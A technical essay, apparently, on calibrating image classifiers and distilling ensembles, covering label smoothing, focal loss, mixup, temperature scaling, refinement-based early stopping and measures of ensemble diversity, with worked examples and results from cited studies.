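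Smoothing works here even though, with ε = 0.05, the training target is about 95% and a ResNet-56 is right on only about 72% of new CIFAR-100 images. When Müller and colleagues plotted the activations just before the last layer, the training images of each class formed a tight cluster, but the validation images spread out from it towards the other classes. The network was therefore less confident on many new images than on the training images. This spread is hard to predict, so an engineer has to find a good ε by trial, and each trial is a full training run.

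### Focal loss

If p is the probability of the true class, focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p

where γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues show that its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p

For γ = 3, this factor is 1.13 at p = 0.2, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Training therefore pushes slightly harder than usual on images the network gets badly wrong, and hardly at all on those it already classifies confidently. This is consistent with focal-loss networks having larger last-layer weights early in training and smaller ones later. But with unsmoothed labels the loss is still lowest at p = 1, so focal loss only slows the growth of the logits.

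In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) offer a second explanation. They prove that focal loss is equivalent to raising the network's confidence with a fixed transformation and then applying a proper loss. The network's output before that transformation is therefore underconfident. For example, if 70% of a set of similar blurry pictures show cats and the rest show dogs, cross-entropy is lowest at a probability of 0.7 for cat, but focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 0.56. Focal loss makes the network underconfident on its training images, but its accuracy is lower on new images, and so closer to its confidence. The underconfidence and the drop in accuracy cancel only if γ happens to suit the size of the drop.

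When Mukhoti and colleagues repeated their ResNet-50 run on CIFAR-10 with focal loss, the test NLL stayed low to the end of training with γ = 1, 2 or 3. The calibration temperature was about 1.1 for focal loss and 2.5 to 2.8 for cross-entropy, so the focal-loss logits needed little correction. Focal loss can also make a network underconfident. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) describes a variant, dual focal loss, that addresses this by including the probability of the second most likely class in the weighting.

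### Mixup and logit normalisation

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, usually drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution and unrelated to the weight-decay λ. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by only ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. For two images of different classes, the larger target averages 0.90 with α = 0.2 and 0.75 with α = 1. Random blending also makes memorising harder, because the network almost never receives the same input twice.

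Thulasidasan and colleagues reported in 2019 that mixup improves calibration. Mixup puts a looser limit on the logits than label smoothing does, because classes that appear in neither of the blended images still have targets of zero. Test images are also unblended, so the training targets don't directly determine the network's confidence on them.

Logit normalisation, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, computes the training loss from s · z/‖z‖, where z is the logit vector, ‖z‖ is its length and s is a constant. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so training can lower it only by changing the direction of z. With K classes, the largest possible gap between the highest normalised logit and the next highest is s · √(K/(K − 1)). For ten classes and s = 5, this limits the confidence computed from the normalised logits to about 0.96, while s = 25 allows it to reach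 almost 1.

Normalising the logits during training removes cross-entropy's incentive to make them longer, but it doesn't determine how confident the network should be. The loss doesn't control the length of the unnormalised logits, so using them on new images gives them an arbitrary scale, while keeping the normalisation means the constant s sets the scale. Either way, it makes sense to fit a calibration temperature afterwards.

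### Whether the gain survives temperature scaling

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that regularised networks are better calibrated before post-hoc correction but harder to improve with it. Berta and colleagues summarise the finding as regularisation improving calibration before post-hoc correction but not after it. This is likely because a penalty on confidence can shrink the differences in confidence between easy and hard images as well as lower confidence overall.

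Suppose two networks are tested on a two-class set of images, half of them easy and half hard. Both networks are right on 98% of the easy images and 70% of the hard ones. The first, trained with plain cross-entropy, is badly overconfident. The second is heavily regularised, and its average confidence equals its accuracy.

| Network | Confidence on easy images | Confidence on hard images | NLL before scaling | NLL after scaling |
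|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.452 | 0.359 |
| Regularised | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

The regularised network looks better before rescaling, but the plain network is better after it. The ratio between the two groups' margins should be about 4.6. It is 3.1 in the plain network and 1.2 in the regularised one, and dividing the logits by T changes neither. These numbers exaggerate what happens in real networks, but they show how a penalty can do harm that rescaling cannot undo, even though rescaling easily corrects the usual kind of overconfidence.

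Wang and colleagues proposed an inverse focal loss, which *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) describes as reversing the weighting of ordinary focal loss.

Minderer and colleagues tested label smoothing in the same way. They trained EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing and measured ECE on images corrupted to varying degrees. Before rescaling, a smoothed network always had the lowest ECE, although the best amount of smoothing depended on the corruption. After they rescaled the outputs with a temperature fitted on clean validation images, the unsmoothed network had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. ResNets behaved similarly. Minderer and colleagues conclude that, for calibration, one should train without label smoothing and rescale afterwards.

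Müller and colleagues' own results for a translation model are consistent with this. The version trained on unsmoothed labels had a lower NLL at every temperature they tried, even though the version trained on smoothed labels translated better.

Some methods may keep an advantage after temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues report that focal loss followed by temperature scaling gave better calibration than the alternatives they tested, and that focal loss had both lower test error and lower ECE than cross-entropy whether they stopped training at the best validation ECE, NLL or accuracy. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) also reports results after scaling. These claims conflict with the summary of Wang and colleagues' finding, and the disagreement may come from differences in networks, tuning and measures. Part of focal loss's benefit may also be available without changing the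 training. Komisarenko and Kull turn the confidence-raising transformation of focal loss into a post-hoc correction, which, combined with temperature scaling, did better than temperature scaling alone on three image data sets.

More fundamentally, one temperature can't correct every kind of error. Chidambaram and Ge proved that temperature scaling fails when classes overlap substantially, and that a training objective based on mixup can give reasonably good calibration in that setting. Their result is about idealised networks, but it is the clearest theoretical case for changing the training. Regularisation can also improve accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do. Label smoothing raised ResNet-56's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.1% to 72.7% in Müller and colleagues' experiment.

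*h-calibration* (2025) objects that training-time methods lack convincing guarantees and require retraining. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods for improving confidence estimates make it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. ECE doesn't reveal this problem, and temperature scaling can't fix it because scaling barely changes the ranking of images by confidence.

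The evidence seems strongest against label smoothing as a calibration method, and more mixed for focal loss and mixup. The easiest way to settle the disagreement is to compare test NLL after scaling in each case. This score improves when a method increases accuracy and worsens when it loses the distinction between easy and hard images.

### Stopping on refinement

Early stopping uses the weights from an intermediate epoch, usually the one with the lowest validation NLL. This limits overconfidence because the logits have had less time to grow. But the validation NLL is the sum of a calibration loss, which temperature scaling can mostly remove, and a refinement loss, which it can't. In image classification, the calibration loss tends to reach its minimum earlier in training than the refinement loss. Stopping at the lowest total therefore gives up some refinement to reduce a calibration error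 that is easy to fix after training.

Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the epoch by refinement alone:

1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation images and record the validation NLL after scaling.
2. At the end of training, keep the network from the epoch where this number was lowest.
3. Use that epoch's temperature for all later images.

The reasoning is clearest in their two-class model, where training has to find both the direction and the length of a weight vector. The refinement loss depends only on the direction, and rescaling the vector to the right length removes the calibration loss completely. Real networks only approximate this, so the NLL after scaling is an imperfect estimate of the refinement loss.

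They tested the rule on a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet, training each ten times per data set for 300 epochs with weight decay and data augmentation. The table gives the average test NLL. They fitted a temperature to every network at the end of training, so the table isolates the effect of choosing a different epoch.

| Network and data | Lowest validation NLL | Highest validation accuracy | Lowest validation NLL after scaling |
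|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |

The new rule lowered test NLL by 2% to 4% compared with ordinary early stopping. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy also rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy hardly changed, so the gain there came from better probabilities. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, the rules performed almost equally well. Choosing the most accurate epoch achieved most of the gain for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but less than half of it in the other three cases.

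These gains are modest, but the method adds almost no computation because it needs no extra training. The main danger is a small validation set. In Berta and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the advantage became clear only with about 1,600 validation examples or more. Fitting and scoring the temperature on the same examples worked as well as cross-validation in those experiments, probably because there is only one parameter to overfit. They also found that refinement can peak before calibration, as it did in their logistic model when a few informative inputs were mixed with many poor ones.

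### The cost to a student network

Label smoothing has a further disadvantage if the network will later serve as a teacher. A student learns from the small probabilities that a teacher gives to wrong classes, which reflect, for example, how much a BMW resembles a garbage truck. Smoothing sets the same target, ε/K, for every wrong class. A teacher that met its targets exactly would give all BMWs identical outputs, and the student would learn no more from them than from smoothed labels.

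When Müller and colleagues tried to reproduce Hinton and colleagues' MNIST experiment, they found that replacing the teacher's original regularisation with label smoothing cut its error rate from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised the student's from 0.74% to 0.91%. They then distilled a ResNet-56 into an AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Smoothing up to ε = 0.6 made the teacher more accurate, but students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse. Students of teachers trained without smoothing beat that baseline at every distillation temperature.

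To measure the loss of information, they estimated the mutual information between the difference of two logits and the identity of the training image that produced it, using 600 images from two classes. The estimate rose early in training and then fell towards log 2, especially with smoothing. A value of log 2 means that the logit difference identifies only the image's class, which the label already gives.

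Shen and colleagues disagreed in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021). They accept that smoothing erases some information, but observe that it also moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, which can make those classes easier for a student to separate. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, argue that the outcome depends on the distillation temperature τ. They distilled ResNet-50 teachers, with and without smoothing of 0.1, on ImageNet and measured the students' accuracy:

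| Student | τ | Unsmoothed teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 75.4% | 75.8% |

They argue that a higher τ mainly raises the probabilities of the few classes most similar to the true one. The student then learns to place those classes closer together, which undoes the separation that smoothing created. They advise using τ = 1 with a smoothed teacher.

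The advice is sensible, but it doesn't fully settle the dispute. Müller and colleagues' MNIST student matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to a high τ, so temperature could explain that result. But in their CIFAR-10 experiment, they distilled the smoothed teachers at τ = 1 and still got poor students. The larger student in the table also did slightly better with the smoothed teacher at τ = 3. Student size and the amount of smoothing probably matter too.

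Label smoothing also risks making an ensemble less useful for training a student. Members trained on ordinary labels can all fit the training set and still differ in the small probabilities they give to wrong classes. Smoothing gives every member the same targets for those probabilities, so it should leave even less disagreement for the student to learn from.

### Choosing a method

With a few thousand validation images, a good default is to train with cross-entropy on unsmoothed labels, keep the epoch with the lowest validation NLL after temperature scaling, and use the temperature fitted at that epoch. The same score can be used to choose the strength of weight decay. Mixup and focal loss are worth trying if there is computing time for extra runs, and worth keeping if they lower the score by more than it varies between random initialisations.

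Label smoothing or focal loss is more attractive when there are too few validation images to fit a temperature reliably, or when the deployment software can't rescale the network's logits. Smoothing may also be worth using for accuracy alone, but the network then still needs a temperature, possibly one below 1. If the network will teach a student, leaving smoothing out is safest. If only a smoothed teacher is available, the engineer should start at τ = 1 and check that the student beats one trained directly on smoothed labels.

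## Measuring how much the members of an ensemble differ

Large networks can differ a lot on new images and hardly at all on their training images. An engineer should therefore measure an ensemble's diversity separately on the training images, without augmentation, and on validation or test images.

### Four measures

Let pₘ be the probabilities that member m gives for an image, p̄ the average of these over all M members, and y the true class.

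*Functional Ensemble Distillation* (Penso, Achituve and Fetaya, 2022) defines agreement as the probability that two different members predict the same class for an image. Disagreement is 1 minus agreement. Neither measure needs labels, but both ignore confidence, so a member that gives "cat" a probability of 60% agrees completely with one that gives it 99%.

Pairwise KL divergence compares two members' full sets of probabilities:

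KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) = Σₖ pᵢ(k) · log( pᵢ(k) / pⱼ(k) )

It is zero only when the two are identical. Swapping i and j changes the value, so averaging over all ordered pairs of members makes sense.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each member with the average:

JSD = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Here H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k) is the entropy, which is zero for a completely certain prediction and grows as the probabilities spread out. JSD is therefore the uncertainty added by averaging the members' predictions.

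The Jensen gap is the members' average NLL minus the ensemble's NLL:

gap = (1/M) Σₘ log( p̄(y) / pₘ(y) )

The gap is never negative, because −log is a convex function. It equals the amount by which the ensemble's NLL is lower than the average NLL of its members, but computing it requires labels. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that the gap correlates highly with other measures of diversity.

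The table shows all four measures for two members on a single picture of a cat, with cat and dog as the only classes.

| Probabilities for cat | Agreement | Pairwise KL | JSD | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0 | 2.65 | 0.495 | 0.830 |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.097 | 0.026 |
| 0.9999 and 0.99 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |

The last row is typical of a training image that both networks have fitted. One network assigns dog a hundred times the probability that the other does, but averaging their predictions barely improves the NLL.

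Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, argue that the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss is a sensible definition of diversity for almost any smooth loss. With the Brier score, this difference is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. The true label cancels out, so one can compute the difference on unlabelled images. With NLL, the label also cancels out if the ensemble averages logits instead of probabilities.

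Published values are not always comparable. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) gives a formula for JSD that sums the members' divergences without dividing by M, so the result is M times the average. Dividing every member's logits by a calibration temperature T leaves agreement unchanged but alters the other three measures, so a report should state whether it measured diversity before or after scaling.

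### Why the differences vanish on the training images

The collapse follows from the definitions. The ensemble's NLL can't be negative, so the Jensen gap can't exceed the members' average NLL:

0 ≤ gap ≤ members' average NLL

In Soudry and colleagues' long CIFAR-10 run, the training loss was 0.002 after 400 epochs and the validation loss was 0.77. For an ensemble of such networks, the gap would be at most 0.002 on the training images, but it could in principle be hundreds of times larger on the validation images. The members cannot differ usefully on images that they all classify correctly with near certainty.

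JSD has a similar limit. Entropy is never negative, so JSD is at most H(p̄). Suppose that p̄ gives the right class a probability of 1 − ε. The entropy is then highest when the other K − 1 classes share the remaining probability equally:

JSD ≤ −(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) − ε log ε + ε log(K − 1)

With ten classes and an averaged probability of 0.995 for the right one, the upper limit on JSD is about 0.042 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). Reaching it would take about 1,800 members, with nine each certain of a different wrong class and the rest certain of the right one. With four members and the same averaged probability, JSD can reach at most about 0.007. Four members each certain of a different class would have a JSD of log 4, or 1.39.

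Pairwise KL has no such limit. Suppose one member assigns 0.99 to the right class and 0.01 to a wrong class, while another assigns almost 1 to the right class and 10⁻²⁰ to that wrong class. The averaged probability of the right class is again 0.995, but the KL divergence from the first member to the second is 0.40. Lowering the 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises the divergence to 2.25. A large pairwise KL on training images can therefore come entirely from probabilities too small to affect the average. Computing KL from log-probabilities is also safer, because the divergence becomes infinite if the computer rounds the second member's probability to zero.

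The logits can also differ substantially. If two members assign probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² to a wrong class, their margins over that class differ by almost 14. With two classes and a distillation temperature τ of 4, those probabilities become 0.031 and 0.001, a difference that a student could learn. The collapse is therefore most complete at τ = 1, and raising τ recovers part of the difference that is barely visible in the members' original probabilities.

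### Agreement on training and new images

Penso and colleagues measured agreement among 120 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which has ten classes with only 500 labelled training images each. They produced the networks with a Bayesian sampling method that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and adds noise to the training steps. Each mixed image in the table is a mixup blend of two training images.

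| | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on training images | 98.2% | 91.9% | 97.5% |
| Agreement on mixed images | 95.2% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Agreement on test images | 87.9% | 86.1% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble accuracy on training images | 100% | 99.97% | 99.95% |
| Ensemble accuracy on test images | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.8% |

On CIFAR-100, two members disagreed on 28% of the test images but only 2.5% of the training images. A student trained on the training images would therefore be exposed to about a tenth as much disagreement as occurs on new images.

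On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the ensemble classified almost every training image correctly, yet its members disagreed on 8% of them. Two members can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so the average member must have misclassified at least 4% of the training images. The members made these errors on different images, and averaging their predictions removed them. An ensemble's training accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how similar its members are, and the accuracy and NLL of the individual members are more informative.

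These members probably did not fit the training set completely because of the noise in the sampling method. Penso and colleagues note that ordinary training from different random seeds would give slightly less diversity on the training images. For a standard deep ensemble, the difference in diversity between training and test images should therefore be at least as large as in the table.

They also ran an experiment to help separate the effect of training on an image from the effect of the image itself. They divided the training set into ten parts and trained 12 networks on each combination of nine parts, so that every image had 12 networks that had never been trained on it. On CIFAR-100, agreement over the training set was 94.1%, but only 79.0% among the 12 networks that had not been trained on the image in question, even though those 12 shared the same training data, which should have made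 them more alike. The members therefore agree about the training images because they learned the same labels for them, not because the images are unusually easy to agree on.

Nam and colleagues found the same pattern with pairwise KL in an ordinary deep ensemble of four ResNet-32 networks. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images into bins by the lowest confidence of any member, then plotted the average pairwise KL in each bin. Diversity was low where confidence was high, and most training images were in the high-confidence bins. Averaged over all the images, pairwise KL was much smaller on the training set than on the test set. Adding random noise to the training images hardly affected their pairwise KL, but a more targeted change to the images increased it greatly.

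This kind of plot shows whether an ensemble's members differ a little on every image or strongly on a few, which an overall average doesn't reveal. Only the second kind of ensemble can correct many wrong answers.

### Why members differ on new images

Many different functions can fit the same training labels. Fort and colleagues studied which of these functions training finds, using three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and larger experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

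Networks saved at different points in one training run made similar predictions. Networks from different random starts reached about the same accuracy but made much less similar predictions, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles. The difference in predictions is more important than the difference in weights, because rearranging a network's filters can change its weights without changing what it computes.

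Fort and colleagues then tried to get diverse networks from a single training run by applying dropout (switching off random units), moving in random directions from the trained weights, or drawing weights from a normal distribution fitted to the weights from the end of the run. The resulting networks could have very different weights from the original and still make nearly the same predictions. At a given accuracy, separate training runs produced more disagreement than any of these methods, and the advantage grew with harder data sets and stronger networks.

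They also measured JSD for CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. It was 0.384 for five networks from separate runs, 0.153 for five networks from one run and 0.034 for networks drawn from the simplest normal distribution. Members that resemble each other tend to be overconfident about the same unfamiliar images, so averaging their predictions doesn't reduce the overconfidence.

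Researchers often describe each training run as settling in its own basin, a region of weights with low loss surrounded by higher loss. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that the members of deep ensembles reliably end in different basins. These basins are not completely separate, because researchers have found curved paths between solutions along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues confirmed that predictions change along such a path even though accuracy hardly does, so networks with similarly low loss can still treat new images differently.

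Random initial weights and the random order of the training images both make ensemble members differ, and Fort and colleagues found that the initial weights matter more. Even with the same initial weights and image order, two runs on a graphics processor gave different predictions, while runs on Google's TPU chips were identical. An engineer checking whether a change increases diversity should therefore compare the results with several reruns without the change.

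Fort and colleagues also tested a cyclical sampling method closely related to the one that produced the 120 networks, and found that its networks were significantly less diverse than separately trained ones. This is compatible with Penso and colleagues' remark that sampling slightly increases diversity on the training images, because sampling noise can keep members from fitting the training labels exactly, while their shared starting point keeps them more alike on other images.

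### Disagreement as an estimate of error

By a formula that Fort and colleagues derive, two ten-class networks that are each 90% accurate and make their errors independently disagree on about 19% of images. Real networks disagree less. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two networks trained on the same images from different seeds disagree on new images about as often as either of them is wrong. Two networks with 10% error would then disagree on about 10% of images, which requires at least half of each network's errors to be on images that the other also gets wrong.

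Jiang and colleagues varied the width, depth and batch size of ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. When networks shared a training set, test error was mostly between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement between them. Each row of the next table gives their averages for 100 ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between members | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
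|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.098 |
| Order of the images | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.101 |
| Training images | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.049 |
| Training images and random start | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.044 |

A theorem about calibration can explain why two members disagree about as often as a single member is wrong. Imagine an ensemble so large that it includes every network the training procedure might produce, and let its probability for a class be the share of members that vote for that class. Suppose this ensemble is calibrated, and take all the images of cats and dogs on which 90% of members vote "cat". Two random members disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Calibration means that 90% of these images really are cats, so a random member is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.18. The true label behaves like one more member's vote. The same argument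 holds at every vote share, and so for the whole test set.

If calibration is imperfect, error and disagreement differ by at most the calibration error in the table, which adds up the miscalibration over all classes. This limit is loose. For different random starts, the difference was 0.030 and the limit was 0.098. But the rows with smaller calibration errors also have smaller differences, which is consistent with the theory. The theorem applies to averages over many networks, and it doesn't explain why error and disagreement are usually so close for a single pair.

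An engineer can use disagreement between members to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images, but only if the ensemble is calibrated on those images. Checking calibration requires labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* raises the more serious problem that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is where the estimate would be most useful. If members make the same mistakes, low disagreement makes the ensemble look more accurate than it is. I would trust the method for comparing similar networks on familiar kinds of images, but not for deciding whether a network is safe to use on a new kind.

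### Whether more diversity is better

Rearranging the definition of the Jensen gap gives

ensemble NLL = members' average NLL − Jensen gap

so extra diversity helps only if it increases the gap by more than it worsens the members. For decision trees this trade usually pays, and random forests depend on it. Abe and colleagues tested it on 574 ensembles of neural networks, mostly with four members each. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised diversity. In one version, the loss was

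L = ensemble NLL + (1 + γ) · gap

When γ = 0, this loss is the members' average NLL, so the members train independently. A negative γ encourages diversity, and at γ = −1 the loss is the ensemble's NLL.

Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks (LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet). Among ensembles of large networks (such as ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28x10), it harmed 61% and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18s fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% with γ = −0.5 and 70.2% with γ = −0.9. Penalising diversity harmed 56% of the small-network ensembles, but left 74% of the large-network ones as good as before or better.

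Abe and colleagues attribute this to the large share of predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose four members each assign the right class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's NLL is 0.010. If one member's probability drops to 0.60, the Jensen gap rises from 0 to 0.022, but the members' average NLL rises by 0.125 and the ensemble's NLL becomes 0.114. A training term can't be applied only to the test images the ensemble would get wrong, so it spreads out good predictions along with bad ones. In their experiments, an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which diversity increased.

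Two further results support this explanation. Encouraging diversity could help large networks that predict numbers instead of classes, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. It also did less harm to classifiers that label smoothing had made less confident. The collapse on the training images probably adds to the problem, because large networks make almost no wrong predictions there for the extra term to spread out.

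Jeffares and colleagues found that training members directly on the ensemble's loss (γ = −1) did worse than independent training for all eight designs they tried on ImageNet, even though that loss is the one the engineer wants to minimise. The accuracy of five ResNet-18s fell from 68.1% to 62.7%, and that of three DenseNets from 70.6% to 60.8%.

They attribute the failure to what they call learner collusion, in which jointly trained members shift their predictions in offsetting ways and so look diverse without improving the ensemble. Suppose two members both give the right class a probability of 0.8. If one moves to 0.6 and the other to 1.0, the average and the ensemble's loss stay the same, but the Jensen gap rises from 0 to 0.032. The shifts cancel on the training images but not reliably on new ones, so the difference between training and test performance grows.

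Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, found another way joint training can fail when an ensemble averages logits. One high-capacity member became accurate early, and the others stayed poor because they had little left to correct. Four DenseNets on CIFAR-100 had an error of 17.8% when trained independently and 22.1% when trained jointly. Joint training worked better for very small networks. On pictures of clothing, 256 networks with four hidden units each had an error of 16.3% when trained independently and 10.3% when trained almost entirely on the joint loss. These results agree with Abe and colleagues' view that the value of added diversity depends on the size of the members.

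Bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, also makes the members differ more but the ensemble less accurate. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Penso and colleagues, a version of bagging lowered test agreement from 72.0% to 65.5% and the ensemble's accuracy from 77.8% to 74.8%.

Some diversity does not have this drawback. Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles from networks of different designs but similar accuracy. At the same average member performance, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one design. Choosing stronger members helped much more, even though stronger networks made more similar predictions. When the set of trained networks is fixed, it is therefore usually better to start with the best ones and use diversity to choose between those that perform about equally well.

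These results are about training members to differ more, which lowers their accuracy. Distillation instead trains a student to reproduce the members' existing disagreement on new images. Choosing different images for distillation doesn't change the members, so the evidence against forcing diversity doesn't apply to this choice.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) question whether large networks need ensembles. They analyse random features models, whose first layer is random and fixed. Clarté and colleagues use models of this kind to predict a class, but here they predict a number. Each member of the ensemble has more features than there are training examples and fits every example exactly.

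The average of infinitely many over-parameterised random-feature models provably makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The average equals the wide model's prediction plus a term that depends on how a member's random features at the new point relate to its features at the training points, and this term averages to zero. Earlier proofs assumed normally distributed features, but this one needs much weaker conditions. With a small penalty on the weights, the two predictions differ by an amount at most proportional to the penalty. The result fails for members with fewer features than training examples, where averaging acts as regularisation.

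With a finite number of features, the comparison between an ensemble and a single larger model depends on variance. Averaging M members divides the variance of the predictions by M. Giving one model M times as many features also divides it by roughly M, so the two should perform about equally well. Dern and colleagues observed this in random features models and in small fully connected networks that predicted house prices.

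The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. Dern and colleagues cite 2022 work by Abe and collaborators, who found that the predictions of an ensemble of four ResNet-18s correlated strongly with those of one network four times as wide. But the wider network has roughly 16 times as many parameters as a single ResNet-18, while the ensemble has only four times as many. The theory also omits a trained first layer and a softmax on the outputs, both of which matter for classifiers. I think the theory is a good reason to compare an ensemble with a wider network that needs the same computation, but it doesn't establish which will perform better.

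Under the theory, a member's expected prediction equals that of the infinitely wide model, so the variance between members is the expected squared change in a prediction if one member became infinitely wide. Dern and colleagues conclude that this variance is not, in general, a conventional measure of uncertainty, such as how much the prediction would change with more data.

In practice, though, the variance often behaves like a measure of uncertainty. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 modified ResNet-18s to predict the El Niño climate cycle from simulated ocean data. They measured the summed variance of the members' probabilities, which equals the ensemble's gain in Brier score over the average member. It decreased when the training data covered more years, as one would expect of uncertainty due to limited data, and increased when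 a warming climate made the inputs unlike the training data. These findings don't contradict the theorem, because more data can also bring each member closer to the infinitely wide model. They suggest that disagreement can be a useful warning sign even if it can't be interpreted exactly as uncertainty.

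## Choosing the inputs on which to distil an ensemble

An engineer can raise the distillation temperature τ or change the transfer set to show a student more of the members' disagreement than their training images normally reveal. Raising τ is worth trying first because it needs no new images and almost no extra computation.

### Whether a higher temperature is enough

Suppose two ensemble members classify a training picture of a cat. The first outputs logits of 12 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck, and the second outputs 12, 0 and 4. At τ = 1, both give cat a probability of 0.9997, and the KL divergence between them is only 0.001. At τ = 4, the first member's probabilities become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the second's are the same with dog and truck swapped. The divergence rises to 0.072, which gives the student a usable signal about how the two members differ.

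However, τ can only reveal differences between members on the training images. Two members may give the same logits for a training image of a cat seen from the front but very different logits for a cat seen from behind.

Nam and colleagues used a distillation temperature of τ = 4 to distil four ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 into a student with one part for each network. They scored the student by its deep ensemble equivalent (DEE), the number of independently trained networks whose ensemble would have the same NLL. After temperature scaling, the student's DEE was 2.0, about half that of its teacher. Raising τ further didn't help. In their tuning runs, validation NLL was 0.170 at τ = 2 and 0.175 at τ = 5.

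On CIFAR-100, with WideResNet-28x10 networks, higher temperatures worsened validation NLL, from 0.757 at τ = 1 to between 0.818 and 0.835 at temperatures from 2 to 5. Accuracy was slightly higher at τ = 5 than at τ = 1 (81.0% against 80.3%), but these were single runs. NLL may be worse because a high τ makes the student match all 100 logits about equally closely, including those of classes that hardly affect the prediction.

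In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) got a better result from a high temperature on the same data set. They distilled five ResNet-56 networks into one and found that τ = 4 with ordinary crops and flips was a surprisingly strong baseline. Their student copied the ensemble's average and used no true labels, whereas each part of Nam and colleagues' student copied one member and also learned from the labels. The best τ seems to depend on details like these, so it makes sense to try 1, 2 and 4 and compare validation NLL after scaling.

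### Moving the images to where members disagree

Nam and colleagues keep the training images but move each one slightly, in a direction that changes a member's output. The method adapts output diversified sampling, which Tashiro and colleagues developed in 2020 for attacking classifiers. For each training image x, it works as follows:

1. Draw one random weight wₖ between −1 and 1 for each class.
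2. Pick one member of the ensemble at random and compute its probabilities pₖ at temperature τ.
3. Find the gradient g of the weighted sum Σₖ wₖpₖ with respect to the pixels. This is the direction in which a small change to the image raises the sum fastest.
4. Move the image a distance η in that direction: x̃ = x + η · g/‖g‖, with η = 1/255.
5. Run every member on x̃, and train each part of the student to match its own member there.

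The ordinary loss on the true label still uses the original image x, so the student learns the correct label at x and the ensemble members' disagreement at x̃.

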